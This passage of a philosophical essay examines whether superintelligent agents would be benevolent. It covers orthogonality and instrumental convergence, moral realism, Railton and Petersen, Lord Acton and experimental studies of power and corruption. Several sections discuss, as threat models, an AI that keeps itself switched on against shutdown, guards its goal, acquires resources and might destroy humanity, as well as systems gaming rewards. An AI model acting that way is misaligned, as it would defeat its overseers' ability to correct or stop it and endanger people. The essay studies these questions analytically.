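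Pearce accepts that a machine without consciousness could turn all matter into bliss or agony without understanding the significance of what it was doing. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes him as saying that "by definition a super-intelligence is not ignorant". His conclusion that a super-intelligence would have moral concern for others is necessarily true only because he reserves the term for agents that already feel what others feel, and an agent that did not meet this definition could still take over the world.

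Pearce's view is more informative about our descendants. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the source of the 2019 text, he expects humans to edit their own genes to become superintelligent. Such beings would presumably be conscious and could choose to become more empathetic. Pearce thinks evolution has favored self-centeredness for hundreds of millions of years, so they would have to make that choice deliberately. His view of evolution is hard to reconcile with Cannon's hope that survival favors compassion. On his website, HedWeb, Pearce calls posthuman benevolence toward all sentient life "technically feasible but speculative".

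Even a full-spectrum superintelligence might not leave us alone. People accept their own pain at the dentist's, so an agent that felt our pain as its own might still hurt us for a large enough benefit. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to stay as we are, and thinks it might turn us into something blissful.

### Finding the moral truth

Pearce thinks it is irrational to favor a weaker preference over a stronger one just because you can feel the weaker one, whether or not there are moral truths. In his replies on LessWrong, he compares a slave owner who ignores the slaves' stronger wish for freedom to someone who spends her savings and leaves her older self destitute.

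Other philosophers argue that a sufficiently good reasoner would find moral truths and be moved by them, much as Swinburne argued about an omnipotent God. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits the mathematician Olle Häggström with developing the argument for superintelligence:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks (moral realism).
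2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it (moral internalism).
4. Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are) accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism. These figures measure opinion, not the probability that the views are true, but they show that the argument needs a combination of views that is unusual among specialists.

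Häggström calls this combination, together with the view that moral judgments express beliefs, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he replies to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (not the Cannon of the New God Argument), who think a generally intelligent machine could question its goals. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence might discover that killing everyone is wrong, but asks why it would care. He also admits that his earlier defense of the possibility of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, was partly circular. He had assumed that the machine could keep its goal whatever it learned, which may be false if the Tall Order is true.

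One defense of the argument starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If his indifference is irrational, then some things are worth caring about whatever an agent wants. An agent able to discover mathematical truths might discover these too, and might see that ignoring a pain because someone else feels it is as arbitrary as ignoring it because of the day it falls on. But a moral outlook can't be checked line by line like a proof, and it can be coherent and still false. Two excellent reasoners who started from different assumptions might never agree.

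The argument depends mostly on internalism, which may not be enough even if it is true. Internalism guarantees only that a sincere moral judgment brings *some* motivation, and a stronger motivation can override it. A smoker can sincerely believe she ought to quit, feel some pull toward quitting, and still light another cigarette. Many internalists also think that the link between judgment and motivation holds only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. A defender can reply that a fully rational agent would not have weakness of will. This saves the conclusion, but only by requiring more than intelligence, as Swinburne's argument did. Dung objects that even strong internalism restricts only what counts as a sincere moral judgment.

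So if all the premises are true, a superintelligence must have some motivation to act well, but it won't necessarily do so. With the weaker forms of internalism, there is at most a tendency.

Even a perfectly moral agent might not do what we want. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls the hoped-for result "natural alignment" and points out that an AI that found our values mistaken would be morally obliged to disobey us. One likely source of conflict is how we treat the AI itself. The paper also considers whether an AI might adopt values that evolved in humans, even if there is no objective moral truth. Its benevolence would then depend on which of our values it adopted.

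### Learning to be good by learning from others

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts with children. In their second year, infants will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or promise of reward. Three- and four-year-olds will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Railton thinks that children learn much of this for themselves, in the same way they learn how objects and people behave:

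1. Human intelligence depends heavily on language, shared knowledge and working with others.
2. To learn from others, we must trust and cooperate with them by default, and represent their goals and beliefs as distinct from our own.
3. We use these same abilities to recognize harm, unfairness and need, and to respond to them.
4. The benefits of trust and cooperation do not depend on details peculiar to humans.
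5. So an artificial system that developed full general intelligence could have moral responsiveness as a deep feature, which nobody could easily remove without damaging its other abilities.

An informal experiment in Railton's ethics lectures supports the third premise. He asked students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can save them by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step into the trolley's path and stop it with his body. In the other, you wave the five workers out of the way, but another man sees you, steps onto the track and dies. One man dies in both versions, yet 60% to 70% of students opposed beckoning and 70% to 90% favored waving. Most would trust a roommate less for having beckoned, but not for having waved. Railton suggests that people judge such acts partly by asking what kind of person would do them, and that they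 answer using their general ability to model other people. He calls these results only suggestive.

However, the ability to tell who is trustworthy is just as useful to a swindler. The crucial step in Railton's argument is from representing other people's goals to giving them weight. He thinks a machine could do both without having feelings, by giving others' goals "intrinsic weight" when choosing what to do, but that possibility doesn't explain why it would.

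Railton has two answers. The first is that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, though people often imagine them as coldly rational. This suggests that moral and general learning tend to go wrong together in humans, but not that they must in every kind of mind. The second answer is about "Machiavellian" people, who can be intelligent and successful. Railton argues that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is much easier than building one. Self-driving cars would learn faster by pooling their data than by using it to gain an advantage over each other.

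That is a good reason to expect successful *communities* to be cooperative. It is a weaker reason to expect them to treat outsiders well, or to expect cooperation from one very powerful agent that has already learned what it needs from everyone else. Such an agent might cooperate only with copies of itself. Railton acknowledges that children come to favor their own group as they grow more socially sophisticated, though he says shared activities can help counteract this. A further problem is that sophisticated learning may produce our moral intuitions without making them trustworthy, as *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues.

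Railton ends by suggesting that humans are more valuable as partners than "as peons or fodder", and that superintelligent machines should be able to recognize this, especially if they develop by learning alongside us. But that benevolence would be instrumental, and a simulator that created us might never have needed our help.

Railton's argument supports a conditional tendency, because it depends on how the system learns. Two years later, in Lecture 3 of his 2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics, he still treated it as an open question whether, and under what conditions, artificial systems could develop as children do.

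### Working out what one wants

Nearly every objection so far relies on a distinction between knowing things and wanting things. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to blur it. He asks what it would take for a paperclip maximizer to have its goal at all. Do staples count as paperclips? Does a clip 20 nanometers long? Does a clip still count if nobody will ever use it because all the paper and all the people have become clips? Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but never all of them. This leads to his argument:

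1. Nobody can program a complex goal in full detail, so a superintelligence with such a goal must work out for itself what the goal is.
2. It does this best by making its goals and beliefs fit together into a coherent whole.
3. A coherent agent's goals must also fit with those of its future selves.
4. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants, or its own goals from those of its designers.
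5. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from other people's, either.
6. Therefore the superintelligence will look for goals that cohere with everyone's, which is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

David Hume's view of motivation poses a problem for the first two premises. To learn a final goal, an agent seems to need a standard for judging whether the goal is right, but then its real final goal was always to meet that standard. Petersen answers that coherence can serve as the standard because it is too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to learn this way too. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it.

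To support the third premise, Petersen borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense shares the indifference of Parfit's man, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks her preferences conflict so badly over time that she hardly counts as a single agent. But Street also describes a stranger version of the man whose indifference would be perfectly coherent, and Petersen agrees.

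Coherence alone does not rule out cruelty. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen replies that a superintelligence will also know that the boundaries between agents are blurred, and that this knowledge, together with coherence, is enough for ethical behavior. Even if its designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, Petersen argues, it would see that her goals grew out of other people's and would take their goals into account.

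The weakest step is the inference from "my goals came from theirs" to "their goals are partly mine". Children know where they came from and still reject their parents' ambitions. Even if a superintelligence consulted everyone's goals, it would find that many conflict, and it could restore coherence by discarding the ones that didn't fit, possibly including ours. Petersen expects it to handle conflicts between people as it handles conflicts among its own aims, but that assumes it already counts our aims as its own.

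An agent with a simple enough goal, such as making paperclips of one exactly specified alloy, shape and size, might have nothing to work out about that goal, and he accepts that we would then be in serious trouble. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". He finds each step plausible, but the doubts add up, as they do in Cannon's argument.

The argument is more promising for our descendants than for simulators who may have created us. Posthumans would have inherited some of their goals from us, so Petersen's reasoning would give them grounds to respect what we wanted. Simulators would not have inherited any goals from us, so they could make their own goals fully coherent without considering ours.

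## The argument that intelligence does not fix goals

Singer, Pearce, Railton and Petersen all hope, to different degrees, that an agent that understands enough will come to care about others. Bostrom thinks we can't count on it. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not just as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, Bostrom thinks there is a possible agent at nearly every point. One of them is a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

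### What the thesis claims

"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong thinks such cases make the thesis false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for example because it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. These exceptions give no reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, since a goal like counting sand is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

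"In principle" is a bigger qualification. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, which doesn't make them easy to build. He guesses that a machine that values only the digits of pi would be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering and could be wrong even if the thesis is true.

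The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, an agent that learns moral truths won't act on them unless it already wants something that they help it get. Bostrom's thesis fits well with this theory, but he doesn't want to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

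1. Some beliefs do motivate on their own, but an agent has another desire strong enough to override them.
2. An agent can be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate.
3. Some intelligent systems are so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs and desires.

Overriding desires are the easiest to accept, because many people have them. It is harder to believe that a superintelligence would never form moral beliefs, since humans form them all the time and it is supposed to be better than us at almost everything. Bostrom answers that an agent could be perfect at planning and still lack some other faculty needed to fully understand morality. This defends the thesis, but it relies partly on a narrow definition of intelligence, which his critics have attacked.

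### What a denier has to believe

Armstrong defends the thesis by asking what else would be true if it were false. There would have to be some goal, which he calls G, that no highly intelligent agent could have. G might be making paperclips. A denier then has to accept all of the following:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
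3. A human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and every reason to succeed.
4. A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself.
5. No alien society could do any of this either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train an intelligent system to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary pressure could produce an intelligent creature that pursues G.

Armstrong derives the later claims from the first, so a denier must accept them all. He finds all of them extraordinarily strong, and thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature.

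Someone who rejects this argument might answer that a society could pursue paperclips for some other reason, such as a threat, and then paperclips would not be its final goal. Armstrong replies by putting the threat inside the machine. One part measures progress toward a goal G and punishes the rest of the machine if progress is poor. The rest can be arbitrarily intelligent and care only about avoiding punishment, but the machine as a whole pursues G.

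His best argument involves an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If we could build one, we could connect it to a much less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler machine would ask which action leads to the most paperclips, then take it. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Someone who agrees with Pearce could reply that an Oracle that truly understood suffering would refuse to help. For that reply to work, the Oracle would have to refuse every time, however its builders designed it or disguised the question.

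Armstrong also argues against "convergence", the view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers with immoral goals would try to stop their machine from drifting toward morality, and convergence requires all of them to fail, even those who foresaw the drift. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong's opponents don't need so strong a claim. They could accept that a determined designer might succeed and still expect most superintelligences to converge.

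### Possible and probable

The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent, but it leaves open whether one probably would be. Similarly, knowing that a master locksmith could be a burglar doesn't help us estimate how many master locksmiths are burglars.

*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips. He compares it to people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. He thinks intelligence and goals rarely diverge that far, because when they do, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart". This is a reasonable point about AI systems that learn from human writing, which could absorb human values along with human knowledge. But heroin is an awkward example for him, because it can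 change what someone cares about without anyone intending it. Training might do the same to an AI if it rewarded the wrong behavior.

Intelligence could also favor some goals without favoring kind ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals naturally call for more intelligence have an advantage. On this view, the common endpoint, if there is one, is the pursuit of intelligence itself, "neither human morality nor paperclips." Paperclip maximizers would then be rare, but that would not make us any safer.

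In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful picture in which an agent's final goal moves through the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys, it can settle in only one place. But there might be a moderate number of resting places, some good for us and some terrible. In that case, designers would have to start the machine near a good one.

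Even if intelligent agents all settled on the same goals, those goals might not suit us. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if pleasure were the only thing of value. A perfectly moral machine might then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be a poor use of that matter. Bostrom's proposed compromise was to convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for us.

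### Why a bad goal might last

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be intelligent enough to consider whether it should have a different goal, but it would judge any alternative only by how many paperclips it would lead to. Häggström imagines it considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always its current goal.

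Dung uses the same point against the idea that reflection would lead a superintelligence to behave well. Changing a goal is usually bad when judged by that goal. You would refuse a pill that would make you stop loving your children, even if it made your life easier, because you love them now.

There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goals include becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves, and one that drops part of its goal because the part takes up space and would almost never matter. An agent might also change because others care what it wants. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and reads its code. If the prisoner adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. If it refuses, the captor will smash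 it, along with every paperclip that turns up. The prisoner works out that it will get more paperclips by no longer wanting them, so it rewrites itself. (An agent that follows functional decision theory, a theory partly intended to make agents immune to this sort of blackmail, might refuse.)

But only a stronger agent can make such an offer. Nobody can threaten or bribe a singleton into having better goals, so this exception is least useful for the most powerful agents.

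Humans seem to change their final goals without being forced to. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. Dung gives two explanations of why a superintelligence might not do the same. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. This preserves the comparison with humans only by not counting most of what people live for as final goals. His better explanation is that, in many AI systems, the process that sets the goals may be independent of the system's own reasoning.

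Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward and training makes the system better at getting it. Developers can train systems to excel at getting almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have gone around in circles indefinitely because that was how to collect points. The reward acts as a final goal, which the system keeps pursuing however skilled it becomes. He acknowledges two limits. The reward can't be too rare, or the system never learns anything. And nobody has shown that the broad, real-world competence of a superintelligence can be trained with just any reward. If it can't, intelligence does constrain goals, though not necessarily to ones that are good for us.

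### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman considered three ways more intelligence could lead to better behavior. An agent might be kind because kindness helps it achieve its other goals, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these is enough, or likely to happen, in a highly intelligent AI unless someone deliberately designs for it.

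LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a 2012 wiki article by Fox and others, gives much of the reasoning. Humans cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes bad behavior. These incentives no longer constrain an AI once it is much more powerful than we are. Fox illustrated this in a talk by comparing it to how humans treat horses.

A benevolent disposition could outlast the incentive that produced it, as could the goal of keeping commitments, which Bostrom's agent adopts to win others' trust. But an AI would have to acquire the disposition while it still needed others, and one that became powerful quickly might skip that stage. A civilization that became powerful slowly, over thousands of years of trade and politics, is a more promising case.

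The article also describes a moral shift, which it credits to Kant, in which people who were kind for advantage come to value kindness for its own sake. According to the article, this shift is unlikely in a powerful AI because an agent that replaces its goals is less likely to achieve the original ones. But a selfish person who becomes kind also does worse by their old selfish standards, and the change still happens because they don't deliberately choose it. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason not to choose the shift and to guard against it, but doesn't show that its efforts would succeed.

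In the same talk, which Lincoln Cannon summarized in 2010, Fox pointed out that there are a vast number of ways to arrange the atoms in the universe, and that humans could survive in very few of them. Most complex goals would therefore be incompatible with our existence. This argument would be decisive if superintelligences got their goals at random. But there are also far more ways to arrange bricks into rubble than into a house, and houses are still common because people want them and build them. We can judge from the number of bad goals how much damage a careless designer could do, but to judge how likely that damage is, we would need to know how designers actually work.

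### Rigid minds and self-defeating goals

Lincoln Cannon accepted Fox's advice to design benevolence into superintelligence, but questioned the reasoning behind it. He asked whether a superintelligence could succeed at winning chess or wars, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the surroundings that make those goals possible. If it couldn't, he doubted that such a self-defeating mind would count as superintelligent.

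He is right about some of these goals. Making money requires an economy, and fighting a war requires an enemy. But a machine whose goal is to win at chess could get rid of us and play against itself, and one whose goal is to calculate pi needs electricity and hardware but no people. The argument rules out goals that depend on our existence, but most of the goals that worry Bostrom don't depend on it.

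Cannon also objected to Fox's claim that a superintelligence would lack the conflicting goals that make many humans change, and so would not adjust its goal toward benevolence. Cannon replied that animals, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals and adjust their behavior to the situation. He asked whether an inflexible intelligence would really be a *super*intelligence.

However, an agent can be flexible about means without changing its ends. A chess program will give up its queen in one position and protect it in the next, but its goal in both is to win. If Cannon means that a superintelligence must also be flexible about its final goals, he has, like Pearce, put the hoped-for result into the definition. A machine with fixed final goals would be just as dangerous if we called it something other than a superintelligence.

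Cannon developed a more careful objection over the next few years. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), he argued that the constraints Bostrom had called "weak" are strong, because a simple agent can't have any of the innumerable purposes that are too complex for it, and an agent whose purpose undermines itself can't continue unchanged. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he compared Bostrom's paper with his new book and noticed that the book had dropped the word "weak". He still thought the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeated the thesis.

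*The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2015) proposes instead that a simple intelligence can have only simple goals, while a complex one can have simple or complex goals. Possible agents fill nearly the whole square on Bostrom's graph, but roughly the half below the diagonal on Cannon's. Other constraints rule out some of the agents in that half. For instance, a human may be incapable of some goals that suit a butterfly.

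Cannon's correction is fair, but it doesn't help his case, because it rules out only unintelligent agents with complex goals. A superintelligence could still have a goal as simple as counting grains of sand. Under semi-orthogonality, the range of possible goals is widest for the most intelligent agents, so the thesis by itself makes a superintelligence's character harder to predict than a simple mind's.

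The constraint on what lasts is the part that could support benevolence. Bostrom had said that a mind that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent. Cannon adds that a mind with an urgent desire to annihilate its environment might not either. His topic page, *Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, now says that a superintelligence that persists probably has to cooperate and decentralize. This claim goes well beyond the limits on complexity, and it depends on whether harmful powers destroy themselves. Cannon doesn't treat the matter as settled. He warns that people carelessly assume that aliens, machines or posthumans will have goals compatible with ours, which could lead to suffering and destruction.

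### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the orthogonality thesis of depending on an ambiguity. (This is Michael Cannon of Eindhoven University of Technology, not Lincoln Cannon.) They reconstruct the usual argument that AI threatens humanity as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and nobody would be able to control it.
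2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

They accept both premises, but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Fox and Shulman, for example, modeled intelligence on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to predict its surroundings and maximizes whatever reward its designers choose. AIXI can't revise its reward, so it illustrates how intelligence can serve any goal, but it doesn't show whether a general intelligence would keep its original goal.

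Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that plays the board game Go is like the soldier, and it is no threat because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to step back and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realize this could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say the line between the thoughts it can have and the thoughts it can't "seems to be arbitrary".

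Häggström replies that there is no such line. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans is bad, but it might not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes some false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone without affecting the number of wins isn't bad, and the machine is right to reject the claim that it is. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing is bad and ask why it should care.

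Müller and Cannon are right that an agent with broad enough intelligence to be dangerous could also reflect on its goals. They point out that humans do this, sometimes change their goals, and act on the new ones. That does not refute the argument for risk, which can hold if even one generally intelligent agent could think hard about its goal and keep it, as humans also do. In a forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, they agree that AI may still be a risk even if this argument is invalid.

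Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a more promising argument for the critics. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and this defect also made it worse at thinking in general. Then an agent that made paperclips for pay could be cleverer than one that truly wanted them, and the strong version of the thesis would be false. The bad goal would then limit the agent's intelligence in fact, not just by definition. So far the critics have given little reason to think that bad goals require such a defect.

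### Knowing what is right without caring

Railton thought that moral learning and general learning might depend on each other. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis was never about moral ability. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and give the best answers about what one ought to do, and still want only paperclips. This is a good reply to anyone who infers good motives from good moral reasoning, but it is less effective against Railton, who was talking about responding to harm and need as well as recognizing them. If general learning depends on those responses, a system without them would be less capable. But Dung needs only one such system to be possible, and Railton doesn't deny that.

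Dung then challenges the argument that combines moral realism with moral internalism. He asks us to consider amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy.

A strong internalist can't deny that this professor could exist, but would say that the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgment when telling a class that lying is wrong. Perhaps the professor means only that other people *call* lying wrong. Similarly, internalism allows that a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the machine wasn't sincere, which Dung says is not comforting.

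### Why indifference can be dangerous

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to explain why even a superintelligence that wants only to calculate pi could cause us trouble. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares these agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

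Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping that goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology, and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to calculate pi can calculate more digits if it stays switched on and has more computers. Humans might get in its way, and we are made of material it could use. It might treat us well while it needed us, but this benevolence would be instrumental and would end as soon as the agent expected to calculate more digits by destroying us than by cooperating.

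Even modest goals can have this effect. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It might have miscounted, so after finishing it checks the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but if acquiring resources has no downside and the machine has no better use for them, it will keep acquiring them to become slightly more certain.

Bostrom admits exceptions. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires. For example, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken all the resources. If a superintelligence suspects that it is in a simulation, what it has reason to do would depend on who it thinks is running the simulation.

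Finding power useful is also very different from doing catastrophic harm to get it. Suppose an agent can let its makers switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that its favorite is one of the nine, so it will probably want to stay on. This is a real bias toward keeping options open. But the 90% depends on how we divide the future into outcomes, and on the goal being random, which is not how designers choose goals. And an agent that wants to stay on might still not hurt anyone to do so, because its goals might rule this out or it might think the attempt would fail.

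Money is useful for nearly everything people want, yet very few people rob banks. Some people don't because they think it would be wrong. Others would if they could get away with it, but a job is a safer way to get money. An agent among equals faces a similar risk if it takes what others have, because they can fight back or refuse to deal with it. A singleton that cares nothing about us would face no such risk in taking what we have.

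## The argument that unchecked power does harm

A much older argument starts from power rather than intelligence. In April 1887, the English historian Lord Acton wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," in a letter from the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. His colleague Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, had written a history of the papacy that described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton, a Catholic, replied that these popes had built the Inquisition. He thought Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings did no wrong. Acton wanted them to presume wrongdoing, and to do so more firmly the more power a person had held.

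The famous sentence was therefore a rule for judging the dead, and the word "tends" makes it a claim about what is probable. Acton hinted at three explanations of how power does harm but did not develop them into a theory. Authority may corrupt people who were decent before they had it. Bad people may also be more likely to rise, since Acton thought "great men are almost always bad men" even when they have only influence. Finally, rulers may do harm because no court can punish them. Acton called this a "want of legal responsibility" and thought historians had to punish them instead.

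Choosing a country's rulers by lottery would show how these explanations differ. If power changes people, the winners would get worse in office. If the harm comes from the wrong people seeking power, the winners would be no worse than anyone else. If it comes from a lack of penalties, they would behave like ordinary people whom nobody can punish, and would improve as soon as a court could punish them.

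The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a book available from the online library Eliohs, noticed that Acton's sentence about power could excuse the powerful as easily as condemn them. If high office would have corrupted anybody, whoever held it is less to blame. But that doesn't excuse someone who was ruthless before taking office.

### Does power change people?

Observing real rulers can't establish whether power corrupts people, because some rulers may have already been corrupt and sought power for that reason. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

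Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether power corrupts leaders when real money is at stake. Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided how to split points, worth cash, with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. Leaders could keep a default split, make it more equal, or gain 50 points while their followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some could also gain 150 points while their followers lost 180. Taking points always left the group poorer overall.

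About 39% of leaders with one follower and no extra option took points from that follower. The share rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option, and 78% with both.

These differences are large, but they don't show that anyone's character changed. Someone who wouldn't harm a stranger for 50 points might do it for 150, and only the leaders with the extra option could get 150. Leaders with three followers could also gain 50 points by taking 20 from each, which may have felt less harmful than taking 60 from one person. We might see the same results if each leader's willingness to harm others for a given gain stayed fixed.

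The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Beforehand, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the option that took from followers. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after ten they also got the more profitable option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took from followers in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone.

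Temptation probably explains much of this too. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of taking points in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, then to 39% when they got the more profitable option.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two things and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral problems, which came closer to measuring a change in the person. Leaders with power over more followers relied less on moral principles.

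Power may also amplify the character people already have. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. When they felt powerful, people who saw being moral as central to who they were (a strong moral identity) acted less selfishly, while those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders in the Swiss experiment, although honesty and moral identity are different traits, and feeling powerful is different from being able to take someone's money.

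### What the larger studies found

A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, which gives a better idea of which effects are reliable. The largest one on power, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), covers 269,534 participants in 813 samples. It found that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and are less inhibited, and that emotion explains more of the effect on behavior than thought does. Being less inhibited does not necessarily make people behave worse. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the research links power to helping others and speaking up as well as to aggression and sexual harassment.

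Two other meta-analyses examined good and bad conduct more directly. Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behavior, while status, the respect of others, is associated with less. But *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people help, give or cooperate.

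That average may combine two opposite effects. People who felt powerful were more generous than people who felt powerless by about three quarters of a standard deviation when others could see what they did, but less generous by about a third of a standard deviation when nobody could, though this second difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues had only 10 results for visible behavior and 13 for hidden behavior, and their tables list some negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, so I would not put much weight on the exact sizes. If the pattern is real, it suggests that powerful people care about their reputations and behave worse when their reputations are safe.

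Caring less about reputation can also be a good thing. In experiments with 824 people, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues found that people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or help someone when doing so would damage their own reputation (*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*). Having little power creates temptations too. Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022) found that people with less power lie more to make themselves look good.

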